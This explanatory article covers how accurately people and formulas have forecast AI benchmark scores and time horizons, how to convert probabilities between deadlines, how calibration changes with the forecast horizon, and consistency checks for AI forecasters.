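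An update in July 2025 changed most of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, and about a tenth of the tasks rely on live web pages, which can change. The final score of 72.6% is close to the 72.4% that computer science students had achieved on the original tasks, but the two scores aren't exactly comparable.

About a third of respondents also gave usable 80% intervals. These contained the result 87% of the time for SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and 81% on average across the five tests. The average is almost exactly the intended 80%, but it depends on just five outcomes. A slightly higher or lower top score on Cybench would have changed whether many intervals contained the result.

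The respondents were less prepared for progress in biology. Their median forecast was a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI counts this as having happened. Many had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help. Their error was much smaller than the virology study's, though, and the outcome is debatable because OpenAI changed its rating system during the year. Binksmith and colleagues had expected to leave the question unresolved.

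### People against formulas

The survey and the fitted curve can be compared directly on three tests. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* provides another set of forecasts for all five tests, though only three to five people answered each question.

| Test | AI Digest survey | Pimpale and colleagues | Metaculus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 87% | 77.3% | 80.9% |
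| Cybench | 62% | 66% | 62.3% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.01 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | 60% | – | 52.3% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | – | 14% | 40.7% |

Neither the survey nor the curve was clearly more accurate overall. The curve was 1 point closer to the actual score on SWE-bench Verified and 4 points closer on Cybench, but much further off on RE-Bench, where it was based only on results from weakly tuned agents. Pimpale and colleagues also had a small advantage because they published a few weeks after the survey closed.

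The survey and the curve were both too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench and RE-Bench, so averaging them would have corrected very little. They probably shared these errors because both were based on a few early scores, without information about how hard developers would try to improve on each test.

In the survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate (p = 0.39).

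### Three to four hours by the end of 2026

To measure a model's time horizon, METR estimates how long each of its software tasks takes a human expert, then fits a curve for the model's chance of success as tasks get longer, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 80%. It is much shorter than the 50% horizon. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes and its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*.

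From 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a regular panel to forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median answers of 3.4 hours for AI experts, 3.5 hours for superforecasters and 3 hours for the public. The best measured horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Mythos Preview.

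That result exceeded the public's median but fell 18 minutes short of the experts' and 24 minutes short of the superforecasters'. With more than seven months of the year left, AI had already made almost all the progress that the experts and superforecasters expected for the year. Traders on the prediction market Manifold were less likely to have been surprised. While the question *Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* was still open, they gave an 86% chance that a model would reach an 80% horizon of at least three hours during 2026.

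Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two weeks before the survey opened, so the panel was partly forecasting a measurement of a model that already existed. METR takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and doesn't evaluate every model, so its results can be well behind the frontier.

The medians are almost exactly what a simple extrapolation gives. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The end of the year was 8.4 months away, and

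1.5 hours × 2^(8.4/7) = 3.4 hours.

Starting the same trend from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours on 7 April gives 7.4 hours by the end of the year. That is probably too high for a central estimate, because Mythos Preview may have been ahead of the trend. But the panel's starting point left out Mythos Preview, the best model. Including it moves the starting point by only two weeks and more than doubles the forecast.

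The panel's longer forecast is harder to defend. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours during 2026 means doubling about every seven months, but if the horizon then takes until the end of 2030 to reach eight hours, it doubles only about every three years. The superforecasters' answers also imply a slowdown, to one doubling every 20 months.

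Later doublings may well be harder than earlier ones. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. But difficulty rises steadily with each doubling beyond 30 minutes, so this result gives no reason to expect a sudden slowdown at three hours. The two medians come from separate questions, and the experts may not have compared their answers.

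The final score for 2026 may be hard to establish. When METR added Mythos Preview, it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities they track were also becoming harder to measure.

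On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would exceed 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. Claude Opus 4.5 led at the time with about five hours. METR soon estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and in March Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast had been much too conservative. However, the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the estimate was weak evidence that the forecast was too low.

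Formulas for predicting time horizons have given results that were too high, too low, or hard to check. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted a 50% horizon of about 16 hours, based on the relationship between general capability scores and METR's results for earlier models. That is right at the limit of what METR can measure. A participant in the discussion of the system card converted the model's SWE-bench Verified score into an 80% horizon of 11 hours, more than three times METR's later figure. The participant distrusted the conversion because small score differences near the top of a test can correspond to almost any difference in ability.

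A long horizon on METR's tasks also doesn't guarantee that a model can handle ordinary work of the same length. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data published by OpenAI and Google, that models manage much shorter tasks inside those companies, and that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest. Even a correct forecast of METR's figure is therefore limited evidence of what models can do in ordinary work.

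### Do the errors run one way?

More of these forecasts were too slow than too fast, and the one furthest off, in the virology study, was years too slow. But forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were repeatedly too fast. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very rapid progress, predicted a score of 85% by the end of August 2025, when the best was about 75%, according to a comment on tdo's post. One of the scenario's graphs showed an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, according to another commenter. The best measured horizon was still 1.5 hours in April 2026.

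Cotra has also erred in both directions. Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey but, reviewing those forecasts for Planned Obsolescence, found them somewhat too high on benchmarks. Read alone, the later article on underestimating AI would give a different impression.

The survey's median forecasts were too low on four of five tests. If each forecast were equally likely to be too high or too low, independently of the others, at least four of five would be too low 19% of the time. Two of the four low forecasts were so close to the result that the direction of their error is uninformative.

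Checking long-range forecasts early exaggerates their tendency to be too slow. If someone predicts in 2025 that models will reach a threshold in 2031, an early crossing can prove the forecast too slow at any time, but nobody can show that it was too fast until 2031 has passed. For the same reason, the panel's forecast of METR's figure could look too low in May, but it can't turn out too high until the year ends.

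Asking many questions makes early misses likely even for a good forecaster. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about thirteen AI capabilities in its biological study, and found that models had reached one and probably a second within months. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each capability a 50% chance of arriving within five years, and the hazard is constant, each has a 7% chance of arriving in the first six months. If the arrivals are also independent, there is a 59% chance of at least one in that time and a 21% chance of two or more. Two early arrivals are therefore some evidence that the experts' forecasts were too late, but much weaker evidence than either arrival seems to be when considered alone.

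A reasonable forecast can look like a miss when the event happens early. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, November 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Ten months later, OpenAI published a solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Live Science. The 60% forecast was on the right side of 50% and has a Brier score of 0.16. Because it covered the whole period to 2040, it doesn't show how surprised the experts would have been by a solution in 2026.

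The AI Digest survey is the fairest sample of the four main cases, because its organisers chose the questions in advance and scored them all on the same date. On the four tests with percentage scores, its median forecasts were 6.6 points too low on average. Correcting the starting score for Cybench would reduce the average error to about 4 points.

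## Short deadlines and long ones

A probability for a distant deadline also implies probabilities for nearer ones. Experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. If this is equally likely in each year until it happens, their forecast implies a 6% chance in the first year, which is when OpenAI published its solution. Most people are not scope sensitive enough, meaning that they change their probabilities too little when the deadline or the threshold changes.

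### The Assad experiment

The best-known evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which won a series of forecasting tournaments run by the US intelligence community. Its researchers studied over a million forecasts by thousands of volunteers about more than 500 world events, according to *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments*. After the first year, they put the most accurate 2% of volunteers into elite teams of "superforecasters" (Association for Psychological Science, *Superforecasters*). *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reported that these people stayed highly accurate two years in a row instead of falling back towards the average, so their first results were not mainly luck.

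The experiment concerned Syria in early 2012, when rebels had reached the capital and soldiers were deserting, but President Bashar al-Assad still had well-armed supporters and strong allies. The researchers asked one randomly chosen group how likely the regime was to fall within three months, and another how likely within six. They did this separately with superforecasters and ordinary forecasters. Philip Tetlock, who led the project with Barbara Mellers, gives the results in *Superforecasting*, written with Dan Gardner.

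| | Within three months | Within six months | Six-month figure implied by a constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 40% | 41% | 64% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 28% |

The ordinary forecasters' answers are consistent only if the risk to Assad's regime was about to almost disappear. They imply a 40% chance that the regime would fall in the first three months but, if it survived those, less than a 2% chance (1/60) that it would fall in the next three. The superforecasters' answers imply 15% and then 11%, a believable decline. Nobody saw both versions of the question, so the superforecasters could not have compared their answers to make them consistent.

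The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had predicted that the deadline would make almost no difference. People tend to replace a hard question with an easier one. In this case, the easier question is whether the arguments for the regime's fall outweigh those against it, which doesn't involve a deadline. In earlier research on how people value wildlife, whether 2,000 or 200,000 migratory birds had died made no difference to how much people valued the birds.

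In a class published by Edge, Tetlock connected this to another error. Some people judge a flood that kills 1,000 North Americans to be more likely if an earthquake breaks a dam and causes it than if it can have any cause. The detailed story is easier to imagine, but it can't be more likely. A forecaster can make the same mistake with a vivid account of how one company will catch up by March.

The Assad result was unusually extreme. In the other examples Mellers and colleagues studied, ordinary forecasters did respond to the deadline or the size of the event, but not enough.

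Assad survived both deadlines, and lasted nearly 13 years in all. If we extend the superforecasters' 24% for six months at a constant hazard, the chance of the regime lasting that long was less than one in a thousand. The 24% may still have been reasonable for six months, but a short-term hazard can be badly wrong when extended over a decade. The regime fell soon after rebels took Aleppo in late November 2024. The Good Judgment Open question *When will Bashar Al-Assad flee Syria or cease to be its president?* (rjfmgy, 2024) opened on 2 December and had its answer by 7 December.

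### Converting a probability between deadlines

Under a constant hazard, a forecaster can convert a probability for one deadline, T₁, into a probability for another, T₂:

P(T₂) = 1 − (1 − P(T₁))^(T₂/T₁).

The formula applies to the chance that the event has not happened yet. If that chance is 50% after six months, it is 50% × 50% = 25% after twelve, which leaves a 75% chance that the event has happened. By the same formula, the chance that it has happened is 29% after three months and 11% after one month.

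Scaling the probability in proportion to time gives 8% for one month and an impossible 100% for twelve. This works well only for small probabilities. For example, a 5% chance in six months is 0.85% a month by the formula and 0.83% by dividing by six.

The formula can also help check a set of forecasts for several deadlines. FutureSearch's chances of a clear OpenAI lead (9% by the end of 2026, 46% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030) imply a 41% chance during 2027 if it hasn't happened before then. If it still hasn't happened by the start of 2028, they imply about a 23% chance each year through 2030. The forecasts are coherent, but it is reasonable to ask why the chance is so much higher in 2027 than in the years after it.

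When a score follows a trend, raising the threshold has much the same effect as bringing the deadline forward. scaling01's combined trend line for Chinese models rises by one ECI point every 26 days. The line and its error band imply a 79% chance of reaching 160 by the end of March 2027 but only about a 3% chance of reaching 165. For 165 to have the same 79% chance, the deadline would have to move to early August. The band is too narrow, so the true difference between the two probabilities is smaller, but someone who gave 70% to one score and 60% to the other would still be making the same kind of mistake as the ordinary forecasters in the Assad experiment.

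### When the hazard is not constant

Converting probabilities between deadlines under a constant hazard can produce large errors for AI models. Developers matched 15% of their rivals' record ECI scores within 30 days and, by the Kaplan–Meier estimate, 91% within six months. Converting the 91% to a 30-day figure gives 33%, more than twice the observed share. Converting the 15% to a six-month figure gives 64%, far below the estimated 91%, because the hazard rose over time.

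An announced launch concentrates the hazard on a few days. Suppose a developer says it will release a model on 20 March, and a forecaster thinks the developer has a 90% chance of keeping to that date and the model has a 70% chance of reaching the threshold. The probability of reaching the threshold by 25 March is then about 63%, while the probability by 15 March is close to zero. A constant hazard would give the two deadlines similar probabilities. The 90% should be lower for a developer with supply problems, such as Z.ai, which missed its November launch of GLM-5.5.

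If a developer has just released a model that fell short of the benchmark score, the developer's chance of reaching it on any given day drops close to zero for a while. The chance isn't zero because another model can follow quickly, as when DeepSeek released R1 only 25 days after V3.

The forecaster may also not know which hazard applies. A rival might have a strong model almost ready or might be in trouble, and outsiders can't tell. Three assumptions that all give 50% for six months lead to different answers for every other deadline:

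| Assumption | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | Last two months, if four have passed without the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 11% | 29% | 50% | 75% | 21% |
| Hazard rises in proportion to time | 2% | 16% | 50% | 94% | 32% |
| Equal chances of a fast rival (0.30 a month) and a slow one (0.03 a month) | 14% | 34% | 50% | 64% | 16% |

If the hazard rises over time, the rival is less likely to reach the score within the next month, and more likely to reach it within the next year, than the constant formula suggests. Uncertainty about whether the rival is fast or slow has the opposite effect, raising the probability for the next month and lowering it for the next year, because a fast rival will probably cross the threshold early and a slow one may not cross it even within a year. A rising hazard is probably the better assumption when a rival's scores have climbed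 steadily towards the threshold. The mixture of fast and slow is more realistic for a developer that has published nothing for a year.

### Updating as the deadline approaches

The probability that a competing model will reach the score by the deadline should normally fall with each day that none does. Under a constant hazard, a forecast that starts at 50% for six months should stand at 44% after one month, 37% after two, 29% after three, 21% after four and 11% after five. It falls by about a fifth of a percentage point a day at the start and more than a third of a point a day at the end. Someone who still says 50% after four months has tripled the hazard, perhaps without noticing.

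The fall is slower when the hazard is rising, because the forecaster expected some of the wait. scaling01's combined line puts the central date for a score of 161 at 7 March 2027. If no Chinese model has reached 161 by 28 December, the band implies a 13% chance of a crossing in the next 30 days. If none has by 7 March, the implied chance for the next 30 days is 37%. But the band leaves only a 5% chance of a crossing after 18 June. If that date also passes without one, the forecaster should start to doubt the trend instead of expecting a crossing any day.

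When the hazard is uncertain, each month that passes without the rival reaching the score also makes it less likely that the rival is a fast one. In the last row of the table, the chance of a fast rival falls from 50% to 25% over four such months. The chance that the rival reaches the score in the last two months is then only 16%, compared with 21% under a constant hazard.

News can move the forecast in either direction. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, said that good forecasters usually make small changes, because most news is minor, but move fast when something big happens. His examples of mistakes include both overreaction and underreaction. Some people saw the large crowds in Moscow in early 2012 and thought Vladimir Putin was finished, while American officials were slow to recognise the split between China and the Soviet Union.

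### A deadline next month

A forecast for next month should start from "no change", because in most months a given developer releases nothing important. In the GPT-5 data for January to August 2026, each rival released a scored model every 73 days on average, and eight of the 23 releases reached GPT-5's level. At those rates, a given rival had a 34% chance of releasing at least one scored model within 30 days and a 13% chance of releasing one that reached GPT-5's level.

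If the official score also has to appear within the 30 days, and scores take two weeks on average, the chance falls to 8%. News can then raise it a great deal:

| What the forecaster knows | Chance of an official score at the threshold within 30 days |
|---|---|
| Only the average rates | 8% |
| A release is 90% likely in two weeks | 21% |
| The same, and leaked tests raise the model's chance of reaching the threshold to 80% | 49% |
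| The model came out today and will certainly reach the threshold | 88% |

The table uses the release-by-release method and adds publication delay as a third factor. Even in the last row, slow publication removes 12% of the probability. When the deadline is short, the forecaster should therefore spend as much time on the tester's publication habits as on the developer's plans.

Leaked scores should be discounted, because they may come from a different version of the model, a favourable set-up or another test. scaling01 overestimated Kimi K3's ECI score by 2.8 points even when working from a published result on another index. If a leaked score is only a point or two above the threshold, the chance that the official score will also reach it may be little better than 50%.

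Information that soon goes out of date is also more useful for forecasts with short deadlines. A rumour that a model will launch next week can multiply the probability for this month by five or more, but it hardly affects a forecast for next year, because the developer would almost certainly have released a model by then anyway.

### A deadline next year

Over a year or more, individual launches matter less than how far behind the follower is and how fast it is improving. The forecaster can start from a trend line or from the lags in earlier cases, then widen the range in case the trend changes. At scaling01's rate of one or two such changes in five years, the chance of at least one in a given year is 18% to 33%.

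Suppose a forecaster gives 70% weight to the trend, which puts the crossing nine months away with a standard deviation of two months. The forecaster gives 15% to a faster trend, which puts it at five months with the same standard deviation, and 15% to a slowdown, which puts it at 18 months with a standard deviation of four months.

| Deadline | Trend alone | Allowing for changes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7% | 15% |
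| 12 months | 93% | 81% |
| 24 months | almost 100% | 99% |

The possible changes double the chance of an early crossing and triple the chance that the follower will still be below the score after a year. They hardly matter at 24 months, because the follower has usually reached the score by then even in the slow case. A forecaster who thinks a chip shortage could stop progress altogether should add a case in which the follower never reaches the score. Without that case, any forecast of this kind approaches 100% as the deadline gets later.

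Tests can also disappear before a distant deadline, as the annulled FrontierMath question shows. If a question might become void, the forecaster should estimate the probability of "yes" assuming that it doesn't. This matters most when the reason for cancelling is related to the answer, for example if testers drop a benchmark because every leading model has nearly reached the maximum score.

To keep forecasts for short and long deadlines consistent, the forecaster can estimate the probability that a model first reaches the score in each month. The probability for any deadline is then the sum for the months before it. Tetlock warned that imagining many scenarios separately can push their total above 100%, so it helps to check the sum before looking at any single month.

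### Calibration by horizon

Prediction markets are better calibrated close to the deadline. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, found that a large set of market prices was reasonably well calibrated when little time remained but significantly biased for more distant events. Likely events were priced too low and unlikely ones too high, a pattern economists call the favourite–longshot bias.

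Prices for unlikely events can stay too high when the deadline is far off, partly because a bet ties up money until the question resolves. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening within a year and traders can earn 5% interest elsewhere. A contract that pays $1 if the event doesn't happen is then worth about 90.5 cents today (0.95/1.05). Traders gain nothing by betting against the event unless its price is above 9.5 cents, almost twice its true probability. If the deadline were a month away and the probability were still 5%, that threshold would be 5.4 cents. A long-dated price of 9 cents may therefore be too high simply because traders can earn more from interest than from correcting it.

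Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, found a similar pattern in 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, covering 429,000 yes-or-no contracts up to the end of 2025. Le compared prices p with outcomes by fitting

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of p.

If a is close to zero, a slope b of 1 means the prices are well calibrated. A slope above 1 means they are too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. On Kalshi, the average slope rose from 0.99 in the last hour before a contract closed to 1.32 more than a month before. The subjects differed widely:

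| Subject (Kalshi) | 12 to 24 hours before closing | 2 to 7 days | More than a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.89 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

With the slope for politics, a price of 70 cents a week before the outcome corresponds to a probability of about 83%. With the average slope for prices more than a month before the outcome, 20 cents corresponds to about 14% and 80 cents to about 86%.

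Applying these corrections to markets on AI models would be risky. None of the six subjects is technology, and Le's results show that the right correction depends on the subject. The political slopes were well above 1 even a day before closing, while entertainment prices needed almost no correction more than a month before closing. Le also excluded prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents, which are common in questions with very short deadlines.

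Forecasting websites without real money show a different bias. In a study for Rethink Priorities, Charles Dillon examined 47,548 individual predictions on PredictionBook and the community forecasts for 798 questions on Metaculus. Metaculus forecasts made less than a year ahead were very well calibrated, but at longer range on both sites, events happened less often than people had predicted.

Dillon fitted a correction to half of the PredictionBook data, using only people with at least 25 forecasts. It lowers a 60% forecast to 55% if it looks less than a year ahead, 44% for one to three years and 41% for more than five. Dillon advised against taking these numbers too literally. The correction also can't work for low probabilities, because it would turn a 10% forecast for one to three years ahead into −1.5%.

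Part of the apparent bias may come from sorting forecasts by the time until the question resolved. Many questions resolve as "yes" as soon as the event happens but can resolve as "no" only at the deadline. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 50% chance to each of many events with a six-month deadline and a constant hazard. Every question that resolves in the first three months will resolve as "yes", but only 29% of the rest will. The forecasts would therefore seem much too low for the questions that resolved early and much too high for the others, despite being perfectly calibrated. Sorting by the original deadline would avoid this.

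Dillon suggested that people also neglect base rates. A specific event a few years away can sound plausible, and forecasters are reluctant to give it less than 10%. Dillon cited an estimate from late 2019 that 29% of Metaculus questions resolve as "yes", so 50% is too high a starting point for an unfamiliar question.

### Why long questions can look easier

On PredictionBook, forecasts made more than five years ahead had a better average Brier score (0.140) than those made less than a year ahead (0.162). On Metaculus, longer-range forecasts scored slightly worse (0.167 to 0.169, compared with 0.151). In a separate study of the same two sites, niplav found almost no correlation between a forecast's error and how far ahead it was made (0.02 for Metaculus and −0.02 for PredictionBook).

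These results don't mean that the distant future is as easy to predict as next month, because people ask different questions about it. If many long-range questions concern unlikely events, forecasters can give each a 5% chance and score very well, since few of the events will happen. A question about next month's election may be close to even, in which case forecasters will score poorly however well they understand it. When niplav compared forecasts on the same question, those made closer to the outcome were more accurate on both sites.

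*Compromising improves forecasting* found the same gradual improvement over the last 100 days before a deadline, with a brief setback about 55 days before it. The forecasters' confidence rose mainly towards the end.

Skill can make up for some of the difficulty of a longer deadline. According to Tetlock, superforecasters assigned probabilities 400 days ahead about as well as ordinary forecasters did 80 days ahead. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a similar result, that superforecasters were more accurate at 300 days than ordinary forecasters were at 100, but warns that it may not hold for other kinds of question. Both comparisons come from world politics, where no equivalent of the ECI trend was available to everyone.

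Forecasts become unreliable sooner in some fields than in others. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) contrasts the orbits of stars and planets, which are predictable for billions of years, with the weather, where tiny errors in the starting data soon ruin a forecast. Benchmark scores fall somewhere between, because the general trend is fairly steady but the date of a particular release is hard to predict more than a few weeks ahead.

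For this reason, forecasters should not apply Dillon's correction to questions about AI thresholds. Taking ten or more points off every long-range "yes" would have made most of the forecasts that underestimated AI progress even worse. The correction makes more sense for one-off events with no trend behind them, such as a particular company taking the lead and keeping it for a month.

### Do AI forecasters give consistent answers?

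AI models now produce many forecasts, and they have improved quickly. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced ForecastBench, which initially tested models on 1,000 questions. The best models that year did only about as well as the median public forecast. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026), by April 2026 the best AI had a Brier score of about 0.059 on prediction-market questions, compared with 0.039 for superforecasters. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the comparison.

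A forecasting model can have a good average score and still give answers that contradict each other. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested for this by asking models sets of logically related questions, one at a time. One of their ten checks, called Consequence, requires that if event P implies event Q, the model must not give P the higher probability. This rule applies to nested deadlines and thresholds, because an AI model that reaches 160 by March has also reached it by June, and one that reaches 165 has also reached 160.

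Paleka and colleagues measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that an event happens by March and a 30% chance that it happens by June. A trader can sell the March contract for 40 cents and buy the June one for 30 cents, keeping the 10-cent difference. If the event happens by March, the two payouts cancel out, and if it hasn't happened by June, neither contract pays. If it happens between March and June, the trader also collects a dollar. The researchers ignored violations smaller than the equivalent of giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite.

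| Check | What it requires | OpenAI's o1-mini failed, questions from forecasting sites | o1-mini failed, questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence | If P implies Q, P is not more likely than Q | 27% | 18% |
| Negation | P and its opposite add up to 100% | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | The same question in other words gets the same answer | 56% | 53% |
| Conditional | P times "Q if P" equals the chance of both | 41% | 66% |

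The Consequence check has the lowest failure rates in the table partly because it is the easiest of these checks to pass. Forecasters fail only if their probabilities are in the wrong order, so probabilities that are equal or differ slightly still pass. The ordinary forecasters' 40% and 41% for Assad would pass, as would a model that answers 50% to every question. A low failure rate on this check is therefore not evidence of scope sensitivity.

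The conditional check is more useful for deadlines. A forecaster can ask a model for three numbers: the chance that a follower will still be below the threshold after three months, the chance that, if it is, it will stay below for another three, and the chance that it will still be below after six. The first two multiplied together should equal the third. If the answers are 60%, 60% and 59%, the third doesn't account for the extra three months, because 60% × 60% is 36%.

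This check also correlated most strongly with accuracy. Across the models that Paleka and colleagues tested, its correlation with the Brier score was 0.92 for questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 for questions from news articles. The correlations for Consequence were 0.51 and 0.21. The researchers tested only a small range of models, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the link.

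All these models date from 2024, and o1-mini is far behind today's best, so its failure rates don't describe current models. The method is still useful because it gives an immediate result for questions that will take years to resolve. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks for questions that resolve in 2028.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested newer models on 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. When they asked whether an advance would happen by a certain date, no model was right more than 52.6% of the time, less than the 57% that always answering "no" would have scored. When they asked for the date instead, every model's answers were too late on average, by 9.5 months for GPT-5.4, 12.6 months for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and almost three years for the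 older GPT-4o.

The late dates are weaker evidence of pessimism than they seem, because the test includes only advances that had already happened by March 2026. GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025, so its test covered about seven months. Suppose each possible advance has a constant hazard and an average wait of two years. A perfect forecaster would give a median wait of almost 17 months. The advances that happened within seven months would have taken a little over three months on average, so the forecasts for them would appear about 13 months too late.

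The same limit can make a poor forecaster look good. Llama 3.3 was the worst at identifying how an advance would be achieved but the best at predicting when, with an average error of 4.9 months and 75% of its answers within a year. Someone who answered "February 2025" to every question would never have been off by more than 13 months.

Wu and colleagues did not report whether models gave sensible probabilities for the same advance at several deadlines. In one published example, GPT-5.4 predicted that a finding about opioid drugs would not appear by December 2025 and, when asked for a date, gave November 2029. The two answers are consistent, but researchers published the finding in December 2025.

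Making a model more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that generated related questions and adjusted its answers to reduce conflicts between them. It did better on the consistency checks used for the adjustment, but they found no reliable improvement on other checks or in its Brier score.
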